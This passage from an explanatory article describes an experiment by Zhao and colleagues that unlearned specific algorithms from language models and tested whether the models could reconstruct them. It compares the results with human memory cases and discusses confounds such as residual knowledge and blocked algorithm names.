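The models that reason in writing did better than the Instruct model after unlearning, but they had also done better before. They kept 37% and 44% of their original success rates, while the Instruct model kept 17%. A fairer comparison uses the five algorithms that the Instruct model had solved more than 80% of the time. Its average on these fell from 95% to 17%, while that of Qwen3-4B-Thinking fell from 97% to 50%, as one would expect if written reasoning helps a model rebuild a lost method. However, the two models were trained differently, and the Instruct model could also revise its code over several rounds.

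For 9 of the 20 algorithms, no model ever recovered the method without hints. One of the nine finds an item that makes up more than half of a list by keeping one candidate and a counter. Qwen3-4B-Thinking used this method in 96% of its attempts before unlearning and never found it afterwards. It succeeded every time when given step-by-step instructions, so it could still write the program but lacked the idea. The models mostly recovered the simpler algorithms, and none of the six hardest. Similarly, a person can work out a forgotten multiplication fact but would find it much harder to rediscover long division.

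More reasoning made Qwen3-4B-Thinking succeed more often with algorithms it could already find, but did not lead it to new ones. When Zhao and colleagues withheld comments on its failed attempts, the model wrote less with each round and solved 20.5% of the problems. It solved 30.1% with comments from a copy of itself and 36.6% with comments from a stronger model. In all three conditions, it solved 10 of the 20 algorithms at least once.

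Some of the successes may not be reconstructions at all. Zhao and colleagues checked the unlearning by asking questions about each algorithm, and on average 90% to 96% of the three models' answers contained nothing about the algorithm. But the training had rewarded the models for not disclosing it, so they might still use it when writing code, much as some patients with pure alexia know something about a word that they cannot read aloud. For Dijkstra's algorithm, which finds the shortest path through a network, about 28% of Qwen3-4B-Thinking's answers still gave the method, so its 55.5% success rate on that problem is weak evidence of reinvention. Gemma's success rate on the same problem rose from 52.3% before unlearning to 88.3% after. Zhao and colleagues trained each model only once per algorithm, so chance differences between training runs could be large.

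A better candidate is the method for finding the run of neighboring numbers in a list with the largest sum. After unlearning, Qwen3-4B-Thinking revealed nothing about the method in any test question but still solved 96% of the problems. It could have worked the method out, which only requires tracking the best sum ending at each position in the list. But it may have done the same before unlearning, without ever needing to remember the method. Undamaged systems also work out answers, as LeFevre's students did for about a fifth of their multiplication problems, so one has to know how the model solved these problems before unlearning.

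Zhao and colleagues provide some evidence on this question without changing any weights. They prevented four reasoning models from writing the names of algorithms. Success fell by 23 points on average, and larger models were affected too. Qwen3.8-27B fell from 93.8% to 75.9% and Gemma-4-31B from 98.6% to 77.8%. Apparently the models often name a familiar method and then carry it out, which would be the usual route that unlearning is meant to damage. With the name blocked, Qwen3-4B-Thinking solved the shortest-path problem in 93% of its attempts, in one case by describing each step of the method instead of naming it. But the ban also covered fragments of ordinary words, such as "Short" and "Success", and lowered scores on general coding and mathematics tests by 3.7 and 6.0 points on average, so some of the decline was unrelated to recalling algorithms.

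Unlearning comes closer than pruning or quantization to meeting the conditions for substitution. The models could often recall the method before unlearning and had trouble recalling it afterwards, and written reasoning was associated with more recovery. The damage is specific to one piece of knowledge, but the extra training can change weights anywhere in the network. So even if a model clearly rebuilt an algorithm, as BE rebuilt his multiplication tables, researchers could not tell from this which components had stored it.

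To make sure a model was rebuilding the method and not remembering it, researchers could train one from scratch on text that never mentions the algorithm. Zhao and colleagues consider this too expensive for a large model. A cheaper experiment could train small networks and show an invented procedure to only some of them. If both groups could solve the problem after unlearning, but only the networks that had seen the procedure solved it quickly, the unlearning probably left some of the memory intact.
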